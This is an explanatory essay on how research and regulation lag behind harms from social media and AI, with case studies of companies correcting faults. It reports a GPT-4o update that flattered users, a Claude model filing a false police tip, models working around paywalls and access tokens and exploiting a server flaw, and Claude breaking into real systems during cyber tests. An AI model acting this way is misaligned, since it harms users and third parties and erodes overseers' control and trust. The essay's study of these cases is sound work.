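Researchers still disagree about whether social media has caused widespread depression and anxiety among teenagers. Haidt's side argues that it has. In one British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, those who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. Among girls, the ratio was 2.65. Surveys like this cannot show whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers use it more, so After Babel also cites studies that follow the same teenagers over time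 and comparisons of regions that got fast internet earlier or later. It also cites a 2025 analysis of 32 experiments, which found that people who cut down on social media had fewer symptoms.

Other researchers find small or uncertain effects. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. The psychologist Candice Odgers wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found small ones or none. Haidt's side replies that such averages lump email together with Instagram, and boys together with girls. This is a fair point, because the average effect could be tiny even if the effect on girls who use social media heavily is serious. But it doesn't settle whether heavy use makes girls unhappy or unhappy girls use social media more.

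Experiments have not settled that, because the two sides interpret them differently. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that experiments tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Their co-authors include Orben and Arvind Narayanan, one of the two Princeton researchers who call AI a normal technology. They do not conclude that social media is safe, because experiments depend on assumptions that can easily fail for social media. For example, a student who quits alone may lose touch with friends who stay, but students might spend more time together in person if their whole school quit. Most of the experiments in the 2025 analysis lasted only a week or two, and such studies have mainly recruited young adults, not 13-year-olds.

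The evidence for some harms does not depend on this dispute. An employee of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, wrote that users made about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which somebody threatens to share a victim's intimate images. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. The causes of these harms were clear without a long-term study, so uncertainty about depression was a poor reason to delay acting on them.

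Governments and courts have recently become more forceful. In November 2024 Australia passed a law, effective from 10 December 2025, that requires major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The month after it took effect, the government announced that platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts, which shows that the companies could act quickly when the law required it. We can't tell from this figure whether any children became happier, or how many lost access, since one child may have several accounts and can open new ones.

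Australia's regulator is running a longer evaluation with academic researchers. The limit began nationwide on a single day, so they have no comparison group of Australian teenagers who weren't subject to it.

A New Mexico jury found on 24 March 2026 that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a young woman known in court as KGM. Thousands of similar cases are pending. These verdicts do not settle the scientific dispute over whether social media has made a generation depressed, because a jury can decide whether a product harmed one person without answering that question. The damages could still lead the companies to change their products.

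### Where the correction loop failed

| Case | Early warning | Binding limit | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | Germany 1972; United States 1973, upheld in 1976 | Deciding |
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | 1931, hardly enforced until 1969; ban in 1999 | Deciding, then carrying out |
| New US medicines | Varies | Median of 4.2 years from approval to first safety action, for drugs that had one | Detecting |
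| Social media | 2011 | Australia's age limit, 2025 | Finding the cause, then deciding |

By 1925, scientists had identified the danger of leaded petrol and recommended caution, and the US government let sales resume. It then neglected the check that its own committee had asked for, so the industry could say for decades that nobody had found any harm. Asbestos regulation failed in a different way. After 1930, the British government accepted the evidence and made rules, but inspectors hardly enforced them, and the rules left out many of the people at greatest risk.

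Faster research would help most with medicines, because the regulator can act once it knows about a problem. It would have helped British asbestos workers less in the 1930s, because they needed inspectors to enforce existing rules. Correcting social media's harms required both better research and somebody willing to act on it. Outside researchers lacked the data to establish the cause of teenagers' depression, while Meta had far more data but a commercial reason not to act on its findings.

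## Can research on AI harms keep up with the products?

Scientists have studied social media's effects on teenagers for more than a decade and still disagree about them, while the companies have kept changing the apps. AI companies change their products even faster. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that science has become too slow to assess such products and that researchers and governments need to work differently. Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist, helped calculate in 2019 that technology use explained very little of the variation in teenagers' well-being. J. Nathan Matias leads a Cornell laboratory that studies online life with the public's help.

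### Why the evidence arrives late

The delay tends to sustain itself, according to the University of Cambridge's summary of the article. The dosing chatbot can illustrate the cycle:

1. The company releases the chatbot to millions of people, plans to fix problems later, and spends little on finding out whether parents give wrong doses.
2. Scientists at universities and charities take over the research, with far less money and without the company's logs.
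3. They cannot show in time that the chatbot causes overdoses, because the company has changed it before they finish.
4. Regulators lack solid evidence, so they make weak rules or none. The company tells them that nobody has proved any harm.
5. Weak rules cost the company little, so it still has no reason to pay for research.

Matias says some executives have allegedly refused to spend significant money on safety research without certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

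Chatbots are harder to study than leaded petrol because they adapt to each user. Two parents who ask the same question may get different answers. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* points out that laboratory tests and population surveys can easily miss a harm that affects only a small group.

Companies sometimes face consequences at the fourth step, because a jury can award damages without waiting for a regulator. Juries did so against Meta and Google in March 2026, but that was more than a decade after doctors first warned about social media.

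### Testing remedies before proving the cause

Orben and Matias want to shorten the first steps of the correction loop and run some of them at the same time. They propose public registries where people can report harms from digital products, as they already report polluted rivers. Officials could also add information about AI to existing records, such as those on deaths and domestic violence. Like Reddit posts, a registry would miss harms that people do not notice, but scientists could use it to decide what to study first.

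A related idea comes from the chemical industry, where an independent body ranks products by how much harm they might do. A similar "bad if true" list for digital products would include serious harms that nobody has confirmed yet. Companies could then start designing safer versions before scientists finish their research.

Researchers would also test remedies while they were still looking for the cause. Stock exchanges similarly introduced trading pauses in 2010 before anyone had explained that year's crash. Suppose that finding the cause of a harm takes two years and testing a remedy takes one. If researchers do one after the other, the correction starts after three years, but if they start both at once and the remedy works, it can start after one. A harm that grew with the number of Gemini users would become 1.5 times as large in one year and 3.6 times as large in three. The test may also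 reveal the cause. If overdoses fall when the chatbot asks which syrup a parent has, its failure to ask was probably the cause.

Orben and Matias call the amount of evidence that should trigger such a test "minimum viable evidence". Panels of affected people, members of the public or quickly assembled experts could set the threshold for each harm.

Some remedies need stronger evidence of harm than others. Suppose a correction brings a net benefit B if the harm is real and a loss C if it is not, and p is the probability that the harm is real. The correction is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, so p must be greater than C/(B + C). Making the chatbot ask about the syrup causes little inconvenience. If B is 19 times C, the correction is worthwhile when p is above 5%. Making the chatbot refuse all medical questions would deprive many people of useful answers. If that makes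 C three times B, p must be above 75%.

The threshold would fall if a company obstructed or failed to support independent research and kept its own safety tests secret. Secrecy removes the main reason to wait, even though it doesn't make a chatbot more dangerous. In the example of the AI tutor, waiting was worthwhile only if the tests would reveal something, and a company can prevent that by withholding its data. The rule would also give companies a reason to cooperate. However, some companies have good reasons to withhold data, such as protecting their users' privacy, so somebody would have to decide which refusals count as obstruction.

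### What if the correction is wrong?

With a lower threshold, more corrections will target harms that do not exist or that have a different cause. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) says researchers should first deal with the persistent weaknesses in their studies, so that decisions about AI and children can rest on accurate evidence. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) notes that professional science organisations have reached different conclusions about social media and teenagers and recommended different policies. If experts still disagree after years of research, a panel that has to decide in weeks will presumably make more mistakes.

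Orben and Matias accept that scientists will sometimes be wrong, and want them to manage that risk better. Their main protection against error is that meeting a low threshold of evidence leads only to a test of a remedy, not a permanent rule. According to Consumer Reports, putting a harm on the "bad if true" list would not mean it was confirmed, and items would move down or off the list as evidence came in. Pooling the evidence would also make people less likely to act on a single study when they need several.

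This answers the objection well when a company can try the remedy on 1% of its users and drop it if it fails. It is less convincing for remedies that a government can only apply to everybody. A mistake in Australia's age limit for social media, for example, would affect every teenager there and be hard to detect without a comparison group.

The proposal also needs a regulator with the power to order a company to run the test. A company that refuses to share its data will probably refuse to try out a remedy too, and a lower threshold alone will not change that.

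### How companies shape research on their products

Access to a company's data does not solve the problem if the company controls what researchers can do with it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can influence science without fraud. They can publish their favourable studies and keep the others secret. They can also fund honest scientists whose methods happen to find little harm. These scientists then publish more, get better jobs and become the editors and reviewers who judge other people's work.

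Companies can also demand stronger evidence of harms than of benefits. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to well-being, they accepted results that chance alone would produce up to 10% of the time. When they worked with academics to study the 2020 US election, they used a stricter test that adjusted for the number of outcomes they were examining. In one experiment, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. This result was statistically significant before the adjustment but not after, and would have passed the test Meta had used for benefits. The adjustment is good practice, because anyone who examines enough outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance, but using it for some questions and not others creates bias.

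During the election research, Meta took 63 temporary measures against harmful content. The reviewers of at least one resulting paper did not know about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare these measures to putting filters on factories only while somebody monitors the pollution.

Some problems with the data companies give researchers may be accidental. Researchers in an earlier Meta programme waited almost two years for data, and they had produced several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with known political preferences were missing. In a newer project, four laboratories will receive data about teenagers on Meta's platform but will not be allowed to ask what the teenagers saw. They will therefore have no way to examine Meta's own finding that posts close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with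 3.3% for others.

These ties are common. According to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), about 66% of high-profile papers on social media had an author or editor with industry ties that they would normally have to disclose. A tie does not make a finding wrong, and companies have good reasons to work with leading scientists. But if most prominent studies come from people with ties, outsiders cannot easily tell how much the ties matter.

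All of this evidence comes from social media, so the claim that AI companies will do the same is a prediction. But they have similar reasons to, because they also own the data and stand to lose from bad findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to require independent ethical approval for experiments by companies. They also want governments to give researchers a legal right to data, as the European Union has begun to do. Governments could also make companies publish internal studies after a set time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues admit that companies might respond by doing fewer studies.

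Another way to reduce the lag is to bring in social scientists before a product is released. *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes involving them at every stage of building and using a model. AI researchers would design technical fixes, while social scientists would anticipate what a model might do in a school or workplace. This could prevent some harms, and social scientists working inside the company would have easier access to data. But they would need the company's permission to publish, so someone outside the company would still have to check the product.

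### How old is the evidence when it appears?

Three recent studies of AI show how much the delay depends on the method. The slowest is a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do potentially dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

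Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and generally got further through each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

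So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. AI models' time horizons grow about 4.5 times in that period at METR's latest doubling time, though this does not show how much the models improved at biology. OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models before the trial ended, and the researchers added them partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the most capable systems.

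The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly funded the study, so AI companies do pay for some research into harms. The Forum was also represented on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, which makes it harder for anyone to adjust the analysis to get the answer they want.

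Research on programmers has been quicker. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. It was published in July 2026, about three months after its data ended. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests (proposed changes to code) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. Output grew slightly more among the 246 developers who were active in both periods, so the increase did not come from hiring faster people. But spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the AI cost per pull request was far higher. The company also judged developers by how many pull requests they completed, which gave them a reason to split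 work into smaller pieces.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI with similar developers, before and after the change. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. Because the study compares generations of tools, it shows a trend and will still be useful when the next tool arrives.

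The increase was much smaller for finished software. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI started 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but overall app use did not increase. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the human parts of the work, which AI cannot easily replace, hold back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI, producers would increase their ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%.

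The same limit probably applies to research on harms. AI can help a scientist analyse data and write a paper, but it cannot shorten an eight-week trial to one week. However, companies face this limit too. If they release software much more slowly than they write it, their products change more slowly than the growth in coding suggests, and researchers have more time to study them.

Findings can still go out of date within a year. In 2025 METR reported a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. The trial measured how long tasks took, not how much code people produced, so the later studies don't contradict it. But an employer who read only the 2025 result could easily have concluded that AI tools weren't worth buying.

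The programmer studies were fast largely because the data already existed. Coding agents often leave traces in public projects, for example by listing themselves as co-authors of a change. Agents came into wide use in the first half of 2025. By January 2026, *Agentic Much?* (2026) had used such traces to estimate that 16% to 23% of the 129,134 projects it covered had adopted them. Conversations about fever syrup leave no public traces. With access to the chatbot's logs and hospital records, researchers could probably study the overdoses about as quickly as He and colleagues studied pull requests.

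### A test without the company's help

Outsiders can sometimes test a remedy without a company's cooperation. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms* (2019), Matias reported an experiment on 2,190 discussions in a Reddit forum with 13 million subscribers. A program randomly selected which discussions began with a notice of the forum's rules. In discussions with the notice, the share of newcomers who followed the rules was more than eight percentage points higher, and newcomer participation was 70% higher.

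Matias worked with the forum's volunteer moderators, who could post the notice themselves, so he did not need a decision from Reddit's managers. He also did not need to find out why people harass each other. A busy forum has enough discussions for researchers to collect the data for an experiment like this in weeks.

A private conversation with a chatbot has no moderator, and only the company can make the chatbot ask about the syrup. But hospitals, schools and employers control some of the places where people use AI. A hospital could give half its new parents, chosen at random, a card explaining the two strengths of syrup, and then compare the number of overdoses in the two groups. The hospital would not need the company's consent. However, the test would protect only the parents who got a card, while the company could protect all its users with one change.

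### Economists who want to act early

Research on jobs is harder to speed up because researchers can't run an experiment on the whole economy. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement of the same name, in which a group of economists said that society should start preparing anyway. It had more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organised it with three others, including Anton Korinek, a professor on leave at Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham of METR. Bengio signed it, as did Acemoglu, whose model favours slow adoption. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported two days later that it had nearly 2,000 signatories.

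The four-sentence statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. Poets&Quants (2026) notes that it prescribes no policies.

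The signatories therefore want action before the evidence is complete, but they do not say which action. Korinek argued in the announcement that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". That is a good reason to collect better data and plan help for people who lose their jobs, since both would be useful under many outcomes. It helps much less in deciding whether to tax AI, restrict its use or slow its development. This vagueness probably made it easier for people with different views to sign, including executives of AI companies.

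Economists also disagreed about how AI would affect the number of jobs. Of 16 leading economists The Wall Street Journal had asked a month earlier, eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to a Platformer article reposted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

Research announced by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in August found no widespread job losses, but it did find that an employment gap it linked to AI had widened to 19% among young workers. Even without mass unemployment, this gap could be enough under minimum viable evidence to justify testing ways to help young people into work, such as subsidised first jobs, in some cities but not others.

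## Do AI companies act on what researchers find?

AI companies have corrected some faults within days and left others uncorrected for years. Their speed depended more on the cost of the fix and on who was complaining than on the strength of the evidence. Academic researchers prompted a large and well-measured correction to face-analysis software, but users, lawyers and the companies' own staff prompted most of the other corrections.

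### Audits of face analysis

In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. In some widely used sets of test photographs, about 95% of the faces were lighter-skinned, so a program could fail on darker faces and still score well. Their study, *Gender Shades*, used photographs of members of parliament, with nearly as many darker-skinned faces as lighter-skinned ones. The programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but got 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women wrong.

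Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to the three companies on 19 December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 | Days from notice to new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 189 |
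| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 190 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | |

The researchers had not given the companies the photographs, but the published study contained enough information for anyone to recreate the test. The companies may therefore have tuned their programs to these faces, and the programs may do less well on others. Overall errors also fell, so the programs did not improve on women with darker skin by getting worse on everyone else.

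IBM acted fastest, but its new program still made far more mistakes than the other two. Without the second audit, the only available error rate for the new program on darker-skinned women would have been IBM's own figure of 3.5%. That figure was low because IBM's test excluded answers in which the program was less than 99% confident. A customer who used every answer would have seen about five times as many errors.

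The two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, did much worse than the three named ones, which suggests that naming a company puts pressure on it. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, which weakens this evidence.

The companies may also have fixed mainly what the researchers tested. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited both companies. Police use face recognition software for a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 a US government laboratory tested 189 programs on that task. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

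IBM tried to fix the problem by building a dataset with more varied faces, but it used photographs from the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to this.

In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended sales to the police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. Campaigners and senators had been citing the audits for two years, but the companies acted during nationwide protests over racial injustice. The audits had led the companies to make the product more accurate within months, but restricting who could buy it took longer and needed political pressure.

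### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within about five days. The update made the model flatter users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), fuel anger and urge people to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched the feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. Free users had it back by Tuesday morning, and Sam Altman said paying users would follow that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

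OpenAI could have avoided the harm, because some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. Its managers had to weigh this against good results from automated tests and from a small trial in which users liked the new version. The managers released it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The trial was very unlikely to catch the model's flattery. OpenAI had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers, and then judged the result partly by whether users liked it. A flattering model does well on both measures. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

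This case is good evidence for iterative deployment. Users noticed a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could undo it at once because it still had the old version. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so many of them could have encountered the fault before Sunday night. The company's experts had also detected a problem before the general release, but managers decided to go ahead.

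OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let such problems block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. Its account gives no figures on how much either version flattered users, so outsiders cannot tell how much the withdrawal reduced flattery.

### Wrong answers to voters

Researchers have been warning since early 2024 that chatbots give voters wrong information. That year the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked election officials and other experts to rate answers from five AI models. They judged about half of the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One model said that Californians could vote by text message. Four of the five wrongly said that people in Nevada could not register in the last weeks before an election. Nevada's secretary of state, who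 took part, said "It scared me", according to PBS. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to do better.

Chatbots still often gave wrong information about elections ahead of the 2026 midterms. In May, a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). In October, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published results from testing seven AI services with questions that people commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of cases, the answer could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

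Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date in a third of its answers to voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. The services failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

NPR asked the companies about these results in November. Anthropic reasonably objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used the interface for software developers instead of the one voters use. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the ordinary website. A separate September test supports the nonprofit's results. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 64% of answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were accurate, specific and complete, compared with 89% from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections,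 but confirming this would require repeating the test.

The companies had taken some steps to address the problem. OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to use voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works starting that autumn, according to the newsletter anchorchange. But *The Washington Post* found that such partnerships did not prevent significant errors. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the newspaper requested more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots, covering addresses in every US county. In a guide for a Missouri address, ChatGPT listed a Senate race that was not taking place.

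Unlike most harms, those that affect an election also have a deadline for correction. The nonprofit published its October results eight days before the vote, so a correction that took nine days would have been useless until the next election. Even an immediate correction would have been too late for anyone who had already missed a registration deadline.

Chatbots may have improved between 2024 and 2026, but the drop from one half to 13.9% doesn't prove it, because the two tests used different questions, models and raters. If somebody had repeated the 2024 test every six months, as Raji and Buolamwini repeated theirs, voters would know which companies had kept their promises.

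### Companion chatbots for minors

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, became popular with teenagers. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. The company announced new safety measures when his mother sued in October 2024. In December, when two families in Texas also sued, the company introduced a separate model for teenagers.

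These measures left the main feature in place. In April 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children, tested companion chatbots with researchers from Stanford and recommended that nobody under 18 use them. Character.AI did roughly this seven months later. By the end of November 2025, it had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, 21 months after the boy's death and 13 months after his mother sued.

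More families had sued in the meantime and regulators had begun asking questions, so nobody can say how much the research contributed. It did give the company a specific remedy, and the lawsuits added a financial reason to adopt one even though the company would lose some of its keenest users. That decision was much harder than OpenAI's, since OpenAI lost almost nothing by going back to a version of GPT-4o that people had been happy with a week earlier.

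Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion, and in early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to a court's approval. It is unclear how far the lawsuits caused its failure. Bankruptcy creates a new problem for correcting harms, because a buyer may not have to keep the company's voluntary safety measures, and records of intimate conversations become assets that can be sold. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. Character.AI says that the accounts and data of under-18s will not pass to the buyer.

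### A false tip to the police

Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about a false tip one of its models had sent them. On 18 July 2026, the company was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one of these, a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form suggesting that it might know something about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

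The police learned of this on 7 October, when Anthropic contacted them. They found the tip in the site's records, already marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. The harm was slight because the site had treated the tip as spam, which Anthropic had no part in. Otherwise, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead before the company told them where it came from.

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and similar cases. Models had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token, and had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It notified the government agencies involved, changed its training and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.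 Outsiders have the most reason to trust the suspension, because it does not depend on whether the new training worked.

Nobody outside Anthropic had noticed anything, so no correction would have begun if the company had not searched its own records. A legal duty to report such incidents could shorten the time between finding a case and telling the victim, but it would not help a company find cases.

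### How the cases compare

| Case | Correction lag | What prompted the change | What anyone measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | 66 to 190 days from notice | Research that named the companies | The same test, repeated by outsiders |
| Flattering GPT-4o | 3 days to the first fix, about 5 to withdrawal | Users' complaints and the company's monitoring | No published figures on flattery |
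| Voting answers | Errors still common 32 months after a public warning | Research and press tests | Several tests that are hard to compare |
| Character.AI | 21 months from a death to the ban for minors | Lawsuits, with pressure from regulators and researchers | Little that outsiders could check |
| False police tip | 81 days until the police knew | The company's own search | The tip's fate in the police records |

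OpenAI made the fastest correction on the weakest evidence, a weekend of complaints and no formal study. Going back to the old version was easy, and the fault was embarrassing. Makers of voting chatbots had several careful studies but no equally simple remedy, because election rules differ between states and change between elections. Stronger evidence would probably have helped voters less than a reliable source of facts that the chatbots used.

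Research worked best when it named several competitors and included a test that others could repeat. That conclusion rests on a single case, in which companies could fix the fault without losing sales. When the fix meant turning away young customers, a company followed researchers' recommendation only after it had been in court for months.

These cases cannot show how often companies act on research, because they are not a random sample. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that most audits of AI are internal and the public does not always hear about them. Companies probably fix many faults quietly after a researcher emails them, and they may also suppress findings that never leak.

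### Social scientists in the laboratory

The recommendations in these cases all came when a product was finished or nearly finished. Erik Fisher, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, has tried to intervene earlier. He calls his method midstream modulation because it comes after funders approve the research and before anyone sells the results.

Fisher joined an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado that worked on nanotechnology. He met the researchers regularly to discuss decisions they were about to make. He asked what the problem was, what they were taking into account, what else they could do, and what might follow from each choice, but he did not tell them which option to pick. Fisher reported that the conversations led some of the researchers to change their experiments and how they handled safety and waste. He later led a project that sent doctoral students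 into about 20 laboratories in several countries, usually for 12 weeks, and reported similar changes.

The method is cheap, and it can prevent a harm instead of correcting it. The evidence for it is weaker, because the laboratories had agreed to take part and the people who asked the questions also judged their effect. The changes mostly affected how researchers did their work, and seldom whether they did it at all.

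A university researcher can often switch to a safer material without asking anyone, but an engineer at an AI company cannot postpone a release. When OpenAI's expert testers said that the new GPT-4o felt wrong, they were doing something close to what Fisher recommends, but the managers overruled them. A social scientist might have explained better why flattery was dangerous, but the managers would still have made the decision.

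### The dismissals at OpenAI

An AI company's own safety researchers have access that outsiders lack, but the company can dismiss them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

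The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

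Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. An AI company has secrets worth protecting, including details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But the dismissals' effect on correcting harms depends more on what the remaining employees believe than on who is right. If they think speaking frankly with an evaluator could get them fired, they will do it less often, even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss the three.

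### Embedded evaluators

One response to this problem is to give outside assessors continuing, employee-like access to a company. Anthropic committed to having such assessors, called embedded evaluators, in September 2026. An ordinary evaluator usually receives a model shortly before its release and tests it for a limited time. An embedded evaluator could also follow how the company trains and uses its models, talk to staff, and investigate incidents as they happen.

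An episode from the month before shows why this could help. In July Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did) for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during tests of its cyber skills. Anthropic found three incidents. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August, while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

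METR's involvement helped uncover an incident from about seven months earlier, before METR had examined the transcripts involved. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. People alone could not search on this scale, but using Claude meant that Anthropic relied on it to find its own misconduct. An outside evaluator could check a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared.

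Embedded evaluators can help find problems sooner and make it harder for a company to overlook bad news. But unless a contract or a law provides otherwise, they cannot make the company hand over a document, publish a finding, repair a model or delay a release. They also depend on the company for access, which could make them reluctant to criticise it, much as academics who rely on Meta's data may be. And they need employees who are willing to tell them where to look.

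## Do the technical fixes last?

A company can respond quickly to evidence of a fault and still fail to remove it. Suppose researchers find 50 questions about fever syrup that the dosing chatbot answers wrongly and send them to its maker. Engineers then train the chatbot on those questions until it asks about the syrup's strength every time. It may now ask about the strength of any medicine, or it may ask only when a question looks like one of the 50. It would pass a test on those 50 questions in both cases, but in the second it could still tell a parent who asks about cough syrup to give a double dose.

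A fix that works only on the test can be worse than no fix, because the company stops looking for the fault and researchers can no longer use the test to detect it. To know whether the fault is gone, researchers need questions that the engineers did not use in training.

### Teaching answers or teaching reasons

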